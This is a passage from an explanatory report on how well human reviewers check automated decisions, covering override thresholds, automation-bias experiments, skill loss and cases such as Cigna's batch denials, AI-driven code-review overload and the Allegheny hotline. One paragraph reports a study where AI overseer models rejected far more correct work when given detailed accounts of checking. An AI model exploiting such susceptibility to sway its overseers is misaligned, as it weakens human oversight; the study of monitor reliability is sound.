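The middle row is the original office. Its caseworkers act on suspicions that are right about one time in five, which may feel reasonable to someone looking for mistakes. If all errors are equally bad, it is best to override a recommendation only when it is more likely wrong than right. Even with that threshold, review removes only two errors a week, because caseworkers with this sensitivity can seldom be that sure. A more sensitive caseworker, with a *d′* of 2.5 and the best threshold, would correct about 26 errors, spoil about seven correct outputs and leave about 31 errors. Telling caseworkers to be more or less suspicious changes their threshold but not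 their sensitivity, which improves only with better information or skills. Gaube and colleagues therefore ask whether the relevant cues are accessible, observable and available in time.

The best threshold for overturning an automated decision depends on how bad each kind of error is. If a wrongful refusal is five times as bad as a wrongful grant, a caseworker should overturn a refusal when the chance that it is wrong exceeds one in six, but a grant only when that chance exceeds five in six. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out the general calculation, which uses how often the thing to be detected occurs, the detector's sensitivity, and how good or bad each outcome is. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) adds that someone working with an automated classifier should use two thresholds,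 one for each of the classifier's possible outputs.

An AI overseer's threshold for rejecting work can shift a lot while its detection of errors stays the same. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models accept or reject restaurant recommendations, some with a planted error. Each recommendation came with an account of the checking, which varied in detail. The overseers could always see the evidence that exposed the error, and they caught nearly all the errors throughout. But as the accounts became more detailed, the most susceptible overseer's rejection rate for correct recommendations rose from 58% to 96%. The two most advanced models barely changed.

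By the break-even formula, an overseer that catches every error and rejects 58% of correct outputs improves accuracy only if more than 37% of the outputs are wrong. If it rejects 96% of correct outputs, more than 49% must be wrong. The overseers with these rejection rates were AI models with the evidence in front of them, so we can infer little from the result about how often people notice errors, but the formula also applies to human reviewers.

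### What an override rate can show

Agencies usually know how often their reviewers override the algorithm, because the software records it, but that rate alone doesn't show how accurate the final decisions are. Reviewers in the original office override 58 decisions a week, or 5.8%. If those overrides included all 50 of the algorithm's errors, only eight claims would end up wrong. If they included none of the errors, 108 would. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives a more extreme example, in which an AI is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time. Their joint accuracy could be anything from 33.3% to 100%.

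A higher override rate does not mean better review either. The caseworker in the last row of the threshold table overrides eight claims a week and leaves 48 errors, while her colleague in the middle row overrides 58 and leaves 68. Hennis's suggestion that reviewers should depart from the software often enough to prove that they can would favour the colleague. A rate near zero might come from an excellent algorithm, a careful caseworker with a high threshold, or someone who approves everything without reading it.

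A person's agreement with an AI also doesn't show whether she judged its advice well. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) observes that people who comply with an accurate system will perform well even if they never distinguished its good advice from its bad. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that when a person's first answer matches the AI's, it is impossible to tell whether she relied on it. Accuracy doesn't settle the matter either. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that two designs can produce the same accuracy while shifting people's decision thresholds differently.

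To find *h* and *f*, the agency has to establish the right answer for a sample of claims, including those the caseworkers left unchanged. In the original office, 30 errors remain among the 942 unchanged claims, so an auditor who re-examined 100 of them would find about three, and she would need a much larger sample for a reliable estimate. Overrides can be informative when the right answers are known. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied staff at a child-maltreatment hotline whose risk tool sometimes displayed an incorrect score. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when an override required a supervisor's approval. Finding this required knowing which scores were wrong, which the override rate would not have shown.

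### Sending only some cases to a person

If the agency can identify claims on which the algorithm is more likely to be wrong, it can raise *e* for the claims that people review. Suppose it flags 100 claims containing 25 of the 50 errors and lets the other 900 recommendations take effect. The same caseworkers would correct ten errors and spoil three correct outputs, leaving 43 errors instead of 68. The break-even *f* for the flagged claims would be about 13%. One caseworker would also have 24 minutes per claim instead of 2.4, which might improve both rates.

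The gain depends on how well the flags pick out errors. If they were no better than chance, the 100 claims would contain about five errors, and the caseworkers would correct two but turn about four correct decisions into wrong ones. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found that a model's confidence, the obvious flag, was distributed similarly over its right and wrong answers. Using confidence to choose between the model and people raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. People were right where the model was wrong on just 8.9% of the questions, so even perfect flags would have brought a limited gain.

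The other weakness is the 25 errors among the 900 claims that nobody reads. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of the US food-benefit programme, compares reviewing only AI-flagged cases with a combination that also leaves unflagged cases open to ordinary review. It assumes that 80% of flags point to real errors. If the AI missed some of the errors it could in principle find, 17 jurisdictions would meet the target with flagged review alone and 25 with the combination. With perfect detection, 21 and 27 would meet it. The combination's results worsen more when people fail to fix a flagged error, because a flagged case gets no further review.

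Whether a human check is worthwhile also depends on how long it takes. In the original office, one caseworker's 40-hour week produces 20 corrections, or one every two hours, before counting the errors she introduces. With the better algorithm it produces four, or one every ten hours. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tests an AI reviewer on a similar trade-off. Under its instructions, a full check took 27 minutes and a missed error wasted ten hours, so checking everything saved time only if the error rate exceeded 4.5%. When told the true rate, the AI reviewer almost always checked either everything or nothing, and it switched near 4.5%. An agency that knew its own error rates and costs could make the same calculation for each type of claim.

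### Better than whom?

The EDPS (2025) calls oversight effective when it has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes", but does not specify what to compare the outcomes with. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, offer two standards. Oversight may count as successful if the person and the machine together do better than the machine alone, or if they do no worse than the person alone. The team that scored 84 meets only the second standard, since the machine alone scored 90 and the person alone scored 80.

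The right standard for human review depends on what the agency could do instead. If it could acceptably let the algorithm decide alone, it should expect review to beat the algorithm, since otherwise review adds expense without improving decisions. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) call a combination that beats both the person and the machine synergy, and one that beats the person alone augmentation. They consider augmentation a useful measure where full automation is ruled out for legal, ethical or safety reasons. If a caseworker has to decide every claim, the agency can't use the algorithm alone, even if it is more accurate, and needs to know whether the algorithm makes her decisions better or worse.

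Beating the AI alone or beating unaided people can each be too easy a standard. Schlicker and colleagues had 48 participants, most of them physicians and the rest final-year medical students, classify heart sounds with an AI whose reliability fell from 90% to zero. Participants scored 81% in the first block, below the AI. In the later blocks they beat the AI, but only because it had become so unreliable, and they did worse than unaided classification. An agency that compared its caseworkers only with a failing algorithm would conclude that review was working well.

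It therefore helps to know how accurate the machine and the caseworkers each are on their own. The agency can measure the machine's accuracy by checking a sample of its recommendations. Measuring the caseworkers' accuracy is harder, because some of them have to decide claims without seeing the recommendation. An agency that has shown the recommendation on every claim for years may have no record of how well caseworkers do without it.

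## Why attentive reviewers miss machine errors

The caseworkers in the invented benefits office miss 60% of the algorithm's errors. Some of those errors may leave no trace in the file, so no reviewer could catch them. But in experiments, people also miss errors they have the evidence to catch, even when they know the machine is fallible. Psychologists have several overlapping explanations for this, and few experiments separate them cleanly.

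### Watching for something that rarely happens

Bainbridge observed in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers may automate an industrial plant because they consider its operators unreliable, yet still leave them the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate. Those tasks often include watching the machine and taking over when it goes wrong. Vigilance experiments going back to Mackworth in 1950 had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Bainbridge concluded that watching for unlikely faults is beyond human ability, so an automatic alarm has to do it. But somebody then has to notice when the alarm fails, and operators won't watch it closely either once it has worked well for a long time.

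Unlike an operator monitoring an automated process, a caseworker has to click something every few minutes when a new claim arrives, but this may not do much to keep her attentive. Keeping a log was a classic way to make operators pay attention, and Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Errors are also rare in the benefits office. If five caseworkers share the 1,000 weekly claims, each sees about ten wrong recommendations among 200. With the better algorithm, which is wrong on only ten claims in 1,000, each sees about two.

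A long run of good answers may make reviewers worse at checking. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) summarises his own research, which found that people relied more over time on AI assistants that gave direct answers, and that this reliance made them worse at detecting even obvious errors. The article gives no figures, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

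Bainbridge had a further objection, which would hold even for a reviewer who never tired. If a designer can specify a decision completely, a computer can make it faster than a person and take more factors into account. The person then can't check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge called this an impossible task, since the plant installed the computer on the assumption that it decided better than the operator. How far her objection applies to a caseworker depends on the kind of error. The caseworker can check whether the computer misread a payslip by looking at the payslip, which is much easier than deciding the whole claim, but can't check a prediction that a claimant will commit fraud this way because no document in the file contains the answer.

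### Omission and commission errors

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine, either without checking other evidence or despite evidence that contradicts it.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, measured both kinds of error in a simple flight simulation, which Skitka describes in more detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention, and had to press the right button whenever the plane passed a marked point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced these events and told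 them what to do. The researchers told this group that the aid sometimes made mistakes but the gauges and the map never did. Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

| Average per participant | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, of the six on which the aid was silent | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.92 (65%) | Not applicable |
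| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Only one participant with the aid followed none of its six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all of them. Yet the group with the aid did better overall than the group without it, because the aid was usually right. An employer who looked only at total scores would probably call the aid a success and might not notice the new errors. But the participants added almost nothing as a check on the aid, which was right on 88 of the 100 events and would have scored about as well without them.

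On average, participants underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Those who said that it let them offload responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds, which fits a suggestion by Skitka and colleagues that people try less hard when they share a task, even with a computer. These are correlations from 39 people, so they can only hint at a cause. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey that Schlicker and colleagues draw on, offers another explanation. It attributes both relaxed monitoring and automation bias to how people direct their attention. But if the aid had simply let participants shift their attention from the gauges to the joystick, they should have steered better than the group without it, and Skitka and colleagues found no significant difference.

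Professional pilots made commission errors too. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the alert system falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots before the flight that five other indicators could confirm a fire, but nearly all the pilots shut down an engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

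Experience seems to reduce the problem without removing it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. The share fell from 81.3% to 24.8% for moderately experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones. The product didn't exist, so these figures measure how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from an AI, not how often errors get through in a clinic.

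Skitka's report distinguishes two ways commission errors can arise. A person may act on the machine's instruction without looking further, or may look at the contrary evidence and discount it. Putting the payslip next to the recommendation might help a caseworker who doesn't look, but it would do less for one who looks and then defers. Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the word "over-reliance" for similar reasons. They argue that several mechanisms can produce behaviour that looks over-reliant, and that the usual responses, training and new procedures, don't address all of them.

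### Seeing the recommendation first

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. A caseworker who reads the machine's recommendation to refuse before she opens the file may look mainly for grounds to refuse. If anchoring were the main reason reviewers miss errors, they should catch more when they have to record their own answer before seeing the machine's, an arrangement psychologists call cognitive forcing.

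Schlicker and colleagues tested this in their heart-sound experiment. The 48 participants, 37.5% of them final-year medical students and the rest ranging from resident physicians to chief doctors, classified 40 recordings as normal or abnormal. The researchers said the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had edited its recommendations by hand so that it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block, the sound and the picture on the screen also came from different recordings, as a further sign of a malfunction. Half of the participants saw the recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half listened and answered first, and could revise their answer after seeing the recommendation.

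Participants' average accuracy fell from 81.45% in the first block to 58.33% in the last. Since the AI was wrong on every recording in the last block, participants must have agreed with it on about 42% of them. Anyone who realized this could have scored 100% by reversing its answers. After the experiment, 12.5% of participants volunteered that the AI had become less reliable, and 37.5% reported it when the researchers asked about changes.

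In the last block, participants who answered before seeing the AI's recommendation scored 52.08%, while those who saw the recommendation first scored 64.58%. The authors had predicted the opposite. Each group had only 24 people and each block only ten recordings, so this is weak evidence that answering first does harm. But it suggests that anchoring on a recommendation seen first was not the main problem.

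The researchers acknowledge several limits. Participants worked in a quiet laboratory on one isolated task, without a patient to examine or other clinical information. The AI's reliability fell quickly and always in the same order, so the order of the blocks may have affected the results. A real fault might be subtler or come and go. The researchers also can't tell whether the AI's errors or the mismatch between sound and picture affected the results in the last block more. They expect oversight to be harder in hospitals, where physicians are tired and short of time.

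### Doubting one's own judgment

The participants who judged first stayed about as accurate before seeing the recommendation through all four blocks, but their confidence in those answers fell, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the physicians questioned their own judgment instead of the AI's, perhaps because of the 96% figure.

Given that figure, self-doubt was reasonable. Suppose a physician believes that she is right 80% of the time, that the AI is right 96% of the time, and that their errors are independent. When they disagree, she should expect the AI to be right about six times out of seven. But in the last block the AI was always wrong, so her own answer was correct whenever they disagreed. Someone in her position may examine the case properly, reach the right answer and give it up for what looks like a good reason,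 so telling her to take more care would not address the problem.

Aviation Today suggests that a pilot surprised by the computer may assume that he has lost track of events, not that the hardware or the program is faulty. Bainbridge described a similar problem for a plant operator who takes manual control after a long spell of monitoring. If the plant responds strangely, he finds it hard to tell whether something is wrong with it or whether he has misjudged his own action.

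### Losing the skill to check

That operator's skills have also declined. Physical skills deteriorate without use, and Bainbridge warned that an expert who only watches the machine can end up performing like a novice. Knowledge suffers too, because people retrieve it efficiently only if they use it often. They build it by acting and seeing whether their actions worked, and classroom teaching can't replace that experience. Bainbridge reported a concern that the first generation of automated plants was relying on former manual operators, whose skills later generations could not be expected to have. In the benefits office, the same change would come when recruits who had only reviewed recommendations replaced retiring caseworkers who had once decided claims themselves. The office might then catch fewer errors even though its software, caseload and rules had stayed the same.

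Operators also need to know what has been happening. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process, and that someone who has to take over suddenly can act only on minimal information. A caseworker who sees each claim for the first time, with a recommendation attached and 2.4 minutes to review it, is closer to the operator who takes over suddenly.

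Evidence of skill loss from AI tools is still limited. The trade magazine Medical Economics describes endoscopists who became less proficient after exposure to AI-assisted colonoscopy. Schlicker and colleagues cite a study of this by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). The study covered several centres but was observational, so other changes over the same period might explain some of the decline.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practice on a simulator if that was impossible. She thought it ironic that operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice. A benefits agency could similarly have its caseworkers decide some claims without an automated recommendation.

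In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether feedback keeps reviewers' judgment sharp. They recruited 105 people online who said they worked as doctors and showed each of them 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other 30 as having low sensitivity. The doctors decided whether to give each patient the drug, then saw whether the patient had recovered. The labels did not help predict who would recover, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

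The doctors gave the drug to 89% of the patients with the "high" label and 56% of those with the "low" label. At the end they rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct answer was 50 for both groups, but they gave it 69.5 for the "high" group and 51 for the "low" group. The label had affected which evidence they saw. A typical doctor left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to learn how many of them would have recovered anyway. In a second experiment, the drug did nothing, and the doctors still failed to recognise this.

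These doctors had only the labels and the outcomes to go on, while a real physician would know much more about each patient. But these doctors also got immediate, accurate feedback on every decision, which few reviewers do. If the benefits office wrongly refuses someone who never appeals, the caseworker will probably never find out.

### Rejecting good advice

People also reject advice they should have followed. According to Medical Economics, roughly 75% of studies on the subject have found algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust and override an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. The tendency is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. Spatola likewise found that advice from human experts influenced people's decisions more than advice from an algorithm. The experience that protected some radiologists against bad suggestions might therefore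 make them less accurate when the suggestions are good.

Participants in the experiment by Schlicker and colleagues both rejected correct recommendations and accepted wrong ones. They scored 81.45% in the first block, which means they rejected about 21% of the AI's correct recommendations if they always corrected its one error, and about 10% if they never did. In the last block, the same people went along with an AI that was always wrong on two recordings in five. They made both mistakes because they couldn't tell good recommendations from bad ones well enough, not simply because they were too trusting or too suspicious.

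Checking can also be a burden. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made performance worse, because the operator made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to the workload. She also mentions an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift to keep the operators from switching the process to manual. She links this to the value people place on their skill and to the boredom of a job spent watching. A caseworker who overrides recommendations partly to keep deciding claims herself may have a similar motive.

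*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in ordinary medical practice, compared notes by physicians who had help from a chatbot with notes by physicians who did not. A statistical classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans did not differ significantly. The paper presents this as compelling evidence that the physicians did not adopt the chatbot's text directly. But the trial included no planted errors to test whether physicians would catch them, and the notes would also look alike if physicians had ignored useful suggestions.

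### Whether warnings and training help

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Researchers can test whether this awareness makes people better at catching errors.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned half of the physicians to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

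Three physicians who did not know which advice each participant had received scored the answers for the diagnosis, the evidence for and against it, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' first choice of diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. These averages cover all six cases, so if the whole loss fell on the three cases with errors, participants scored about 23 points lower on those.

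In the trial, 20 hours of training did not prevent the harm. Every participant had the training, so the trial can't show whether it reduced the harm. No group worked without the AI, so the physicians who received bad advice may have done better or worse than they would have done alone.

An older experiment in Skitka's report did compare kinds of training, again using the flight simulation, with 144 students who worked alone or in pairs. All of them learned that the aid could make mistakes. One group heard that they could check its instructions against the gauges and the map, another that they must do so, and a third also heard about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half the crews, the screen added the word "Verify" to every instruction.

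Only the training about the errors made a difference. Students who had it followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those told only that they could check and 3.31 for those told that they must. The training had no effect on omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. One plausible reason is that a wrong instruction gives a person something to check, whereas an omission error starts when the system gives no alert. The result lends some support to the AI Act's emphasis on awareness, although even the best-prepared group followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions.

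Neither the "Verify" prompt nor the second person had a detectable effect on either kind of error, but with only eight crews for each combination of conditions, the experiment could have missed modest benefits. The finding on pairs is also weak evidence against the AI Act's rule that two people must separately confirm a biometric match, because Skitka's pairs worked together. One person operated the controls while the other did multiplication problems between glances at the screen, so their judgments were far from independent.

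Qazi and colleagues' *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) tested a warning that changed with each case. Seventy-two physicians with AI training assessed six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The rating was the average from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The score covered all six cases, so the gain already accounts for any good advice that the warnings led physicians to reject.

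The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show how much each contributed. The traffic light gave a second opinion on each case as well as a warning. That opinion will be less useful when the models make the same mistakes, which Shi and colleagues found they tend to do.

Errors were also far more common in the trial than in most offices. Suppose a traffic light flags 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of correct ones. If half the recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, eight of every nine flags will be justified. In the benefits office, where 50 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong, the same light would flag 40 wrong recommendations and 95 correct ones. A caseworker would soon learn that most red lights were false alarms.

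## Rubber-stamping in agencies, courts and companies

Researchers set the number of cases and the time allowed in an experiment, but in an office managers set the workload, the targets and the consequences of disagreement. The physicians who received flawed AI advice from Qazi and colleagues had an average of 12.5 minutes per patient and faced no consequences for disagreeing with it. Managers' choices can determine whether a reviewer examines a case at all.

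Suppose a caseworker in the benefits office needs three minutes to compare a recommendation with the payslip. Reviewing 1,000 claims a week then takes 50 staff hours, a little more than one full-time job. If she needs 20 minutes to read the whole file, the same claims take about 333 hours, or more than eight full-time jobs. The short check might catch a misread payslip but would miss a mistake that only a letter at the back of the file reveals, so the time allowed limits which kinds of error she can find.

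Five caseworkers with 200 hours a week between them can review 600 of the agency's 1,000 weekly claims at 20 minutes each. The agency could handle the other 400 by hiring more people, making claimants wait, letting some recommendations through without review, or telling everyone to work faster. Working faster is the cheapest option, and it wouldn't show in the records because every decision would still carry a caseworker's name.

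### Cigna's batch denials

Insurance rules in many American states require a company's doctors to review a claim before the company refuses it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how doctors at Cigna, one of the country's largest health insurers, carried out these reviews for some routine tests and treatments. Cigna keeps a list, called PxDx for "procedure to diagnosis", of the procedures it accepts for particular illnesses. Software picks out claims that don't match the list, and Cigna's doctors sign the denials in batches. According to internal documents, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that signing a batch of 50 took about ten seconds.

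Reviewing 300,000 claims at the reported 1.2 seconds each takes about 100 hours. At three minutes each, it would take 15,000 hours, or about 43 doctors working full-time for the two months. At 20 minutes each, Cigna would need nearly 290 doctors. At 1.2 seconds per claim, one person could clear the benefits office's weekly claims in 20 minutes.

Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that Cigna wanted it because paying small bills had been cheaper than questioning them. An ordinary denial passes through a nurse and a doctor, and former executives said that processing one could cost a few hundred dollars. In 2014, company officials considered adding a nerve test to the list. They estimated that Cigna would refuse more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, and would save about $2.4 million. That is roughly $135 a claim, less than the cost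 of an ordinary review, so on these figures the change would save money only if the claims did not get one.

Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of the PxDx cases they had handled. One director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. ProPublica describes no penalty for slow doctors, but a doctor gets no credit on a scorecard that counts cases for opening a file and finding that the list is wrong.

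One of the refused patients, Nick van Terheyden, is a physician. His doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency and ordered a $350 blood test, which confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer who read his medical record overturned the refusal seven months after the test. According to former employees, doctors signing PxDx denials did not see patients' medical records, which in his case contained the evidence against the first refusal.

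Nobody has published a count of how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong, and many may have been correct under patients' insurance plans. But a reviewer who never opens the file neither corrects errors nor adds them, so the decisions are exactly as accurate as the software's list. Appeals would catch few of the mistakes, since Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. If a tenth of the denials were wrong and the people affected appealed at that rate, they would appeal 1,500 of the 30,000 wrong denials.

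Cigna called the report "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In a press release, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as a way to speed up payments to clinicians for a small number of relatively low-cost procedures. According to the company's account in *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*, published by the trade publication Becker's, the tool covers about 50 services, and Cigna pays automatically when the code is right. Otherwise, a physician reviews the claim individually and receives no more than 50 at a time. Cigna says the process cannot withhold care because patients have already had the treatment. The batch limit doesn't settle the dispute about speed, because a doctor could still clear 50 claims in ten seconds.

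Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California found no genuine dispute that the claims of three of the six plaintiffs had never gone through PxDx. A Cigna medical officer had declared that the company sends a separate letter with every PxDx denial, and that it had no such letters for these three. The plaintiffs alleged that Cigna often conceals the tool's role, but they had no evidence to contradict the declaration. Patients can't easily find out how a company doctor reached a decision, or whether the doctor really made it.

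The three plaintiffs lost the claims that depended on the use of PxDx. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that Drozd also dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for denied benefits, but let them amend these claims. According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), he let claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty proceed, given Cigna's own requirement that a human doctor evaluate the need for care. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs asked the court on 30 October 2026 to let them represent a class of three million people.

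### When machines write more than people can read

Software companies have recently run short of review time too, because AI tools have multiplied the work that people are supposed to check. Developers submit a change to a program as a pull request, which a colleague normally reads before it becomes part of the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 802 developers at an unnamed mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit how much engineers could spend on the tools.

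The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people acting as reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The table converts these shares into approximate numbers for every 100 pull requests in early 2025.

| Pull requests | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
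|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 310 |
| A human reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A human approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human reviewed | 11 | 99 |

People therefore reviewed more code, but not nearly enough to keep up. With 1.5 times as many reviewers, commented reviews per person rose by only about a tenth, while silent approvals per person nearly doubled. He and colleagues found much the same when they measured individual reviewers. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but silently approved about twice as many.

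The 146 silent approvals may include both rubber stamps and careful reviews that raised no comments, and the records don't distinguish them. When a pull request has no human review, the record at least shows that no person looked at it. The company still checked changes with AI reviewers, which covered about 84% of pull requests by the end, up from about 19%. It had also begun to approve some changes automatically.

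He and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These coarse measures miss undiscovered defects and code that becomes harder to maintain. The share of reversals can also fall simply because the number of other pull requests is growing. The study therefore shows that human scrutiny decreased, but it can't show whether the company was harmed as a result.

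Reviews that included a comment did not get faster. Among pull requests that received one, the slowest tenth took at least about 63 hours from first commit to merge before the growth began, 114 hours at the worst point in 2025, and about 73 hours in 2026. The company kept up with the growth by routing more work around these reviewers. Its official target counted merged pull requests, which measured the extra output but not the change in who was checking it. The company is an unusually favourable setting for AI tools, so others might see less growth in output and less pressure on reviewers.

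### Targets and the cost of disagreeing

Even a reviewer with plenty of time may follow a program's output if her employer requires her to stay close to it. UnitedHealth, another large American insurer, owns naviHealth, whose software predicts how many days of rehabilitation a patient should need. The newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered (*No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*) reports, citing internal documents, that naviHealth's 2023 target was to keep stays within 1% of the prediction and that staff who missed it risked discipline. This account is second-hand, and the case is still in dispute.

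For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to each patient, an employee had almost no room to act on a doctor's advice that someone needed another week. If it applied to her average, she could give one patient an extra week only by cutting a week in total from other patients' stays. Either way, she might keep the formal power to depart from the prediction, which many laws require, and still be unable to use it without risking her job.

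The lawsuit against UnitedHealth alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed their denials and that about 90% of those appeals succeeded. If both figures are right, appeals reversed fewer than two of every 1,000 denials. The 90% figure doesn't show what share of all denials were wrong, because patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist and alerts police officers to possible matches. In their 2019 report on a trial by London's Metropolitan Police, Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray found that officers overestimated the credibility of the matches. Officers have little time to compare two faces before the person walks away, and letting a wanted person go may seem worse than briefly stopping the wrong one. They can correct a mistake by asking for identification, but only after stopping an innocent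 person.

Officers may also be misled because wanted people are rare, just as most of the traffic light's warnings in the benefits office would be false because errors are rare. If one passer-by in 2,000 is on the watchlist and the software wrongly flags one face in 1,000, most of its alerts will be false. An officer who knows only the second figure could easily believe almost every match.

### What the Allegheny staff could see

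The child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County is the main evidence that reviewers can catch a machine's errors on the job. Call workers there decide whether to send an investigator to a family. Since August 2016, a tool has used hundreds of items of administrative data to produce a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted risk that the authorities will remove a child from home or receive another report. When the score for risk of removal reaches 18, the screen marks the case as a "mandatory" investigation, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

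The county later discovered that a technical fault had miscalculated some of the inputs while calls were coming in. Some database queries had wrongly returned zero, so a family with a long history might appear to have none. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen in 11,802 calls where a worker had a real choice.

Workers used the tool but did not follow it blindly. They chose different cases to send for investigation after it arrived, though the share they sent stayed at about 45%, probably because the county investigates as many as it can. Before the tool arrived, they sent 58% of the cases that its corrected scores would have marked as mandatory, and afterwards 71%. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of those whose corrected score was higher and about 30% of the rest. They sent 66% of all the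 cases that the screen marked as mandatory and 57% of those it had marked by mistake.

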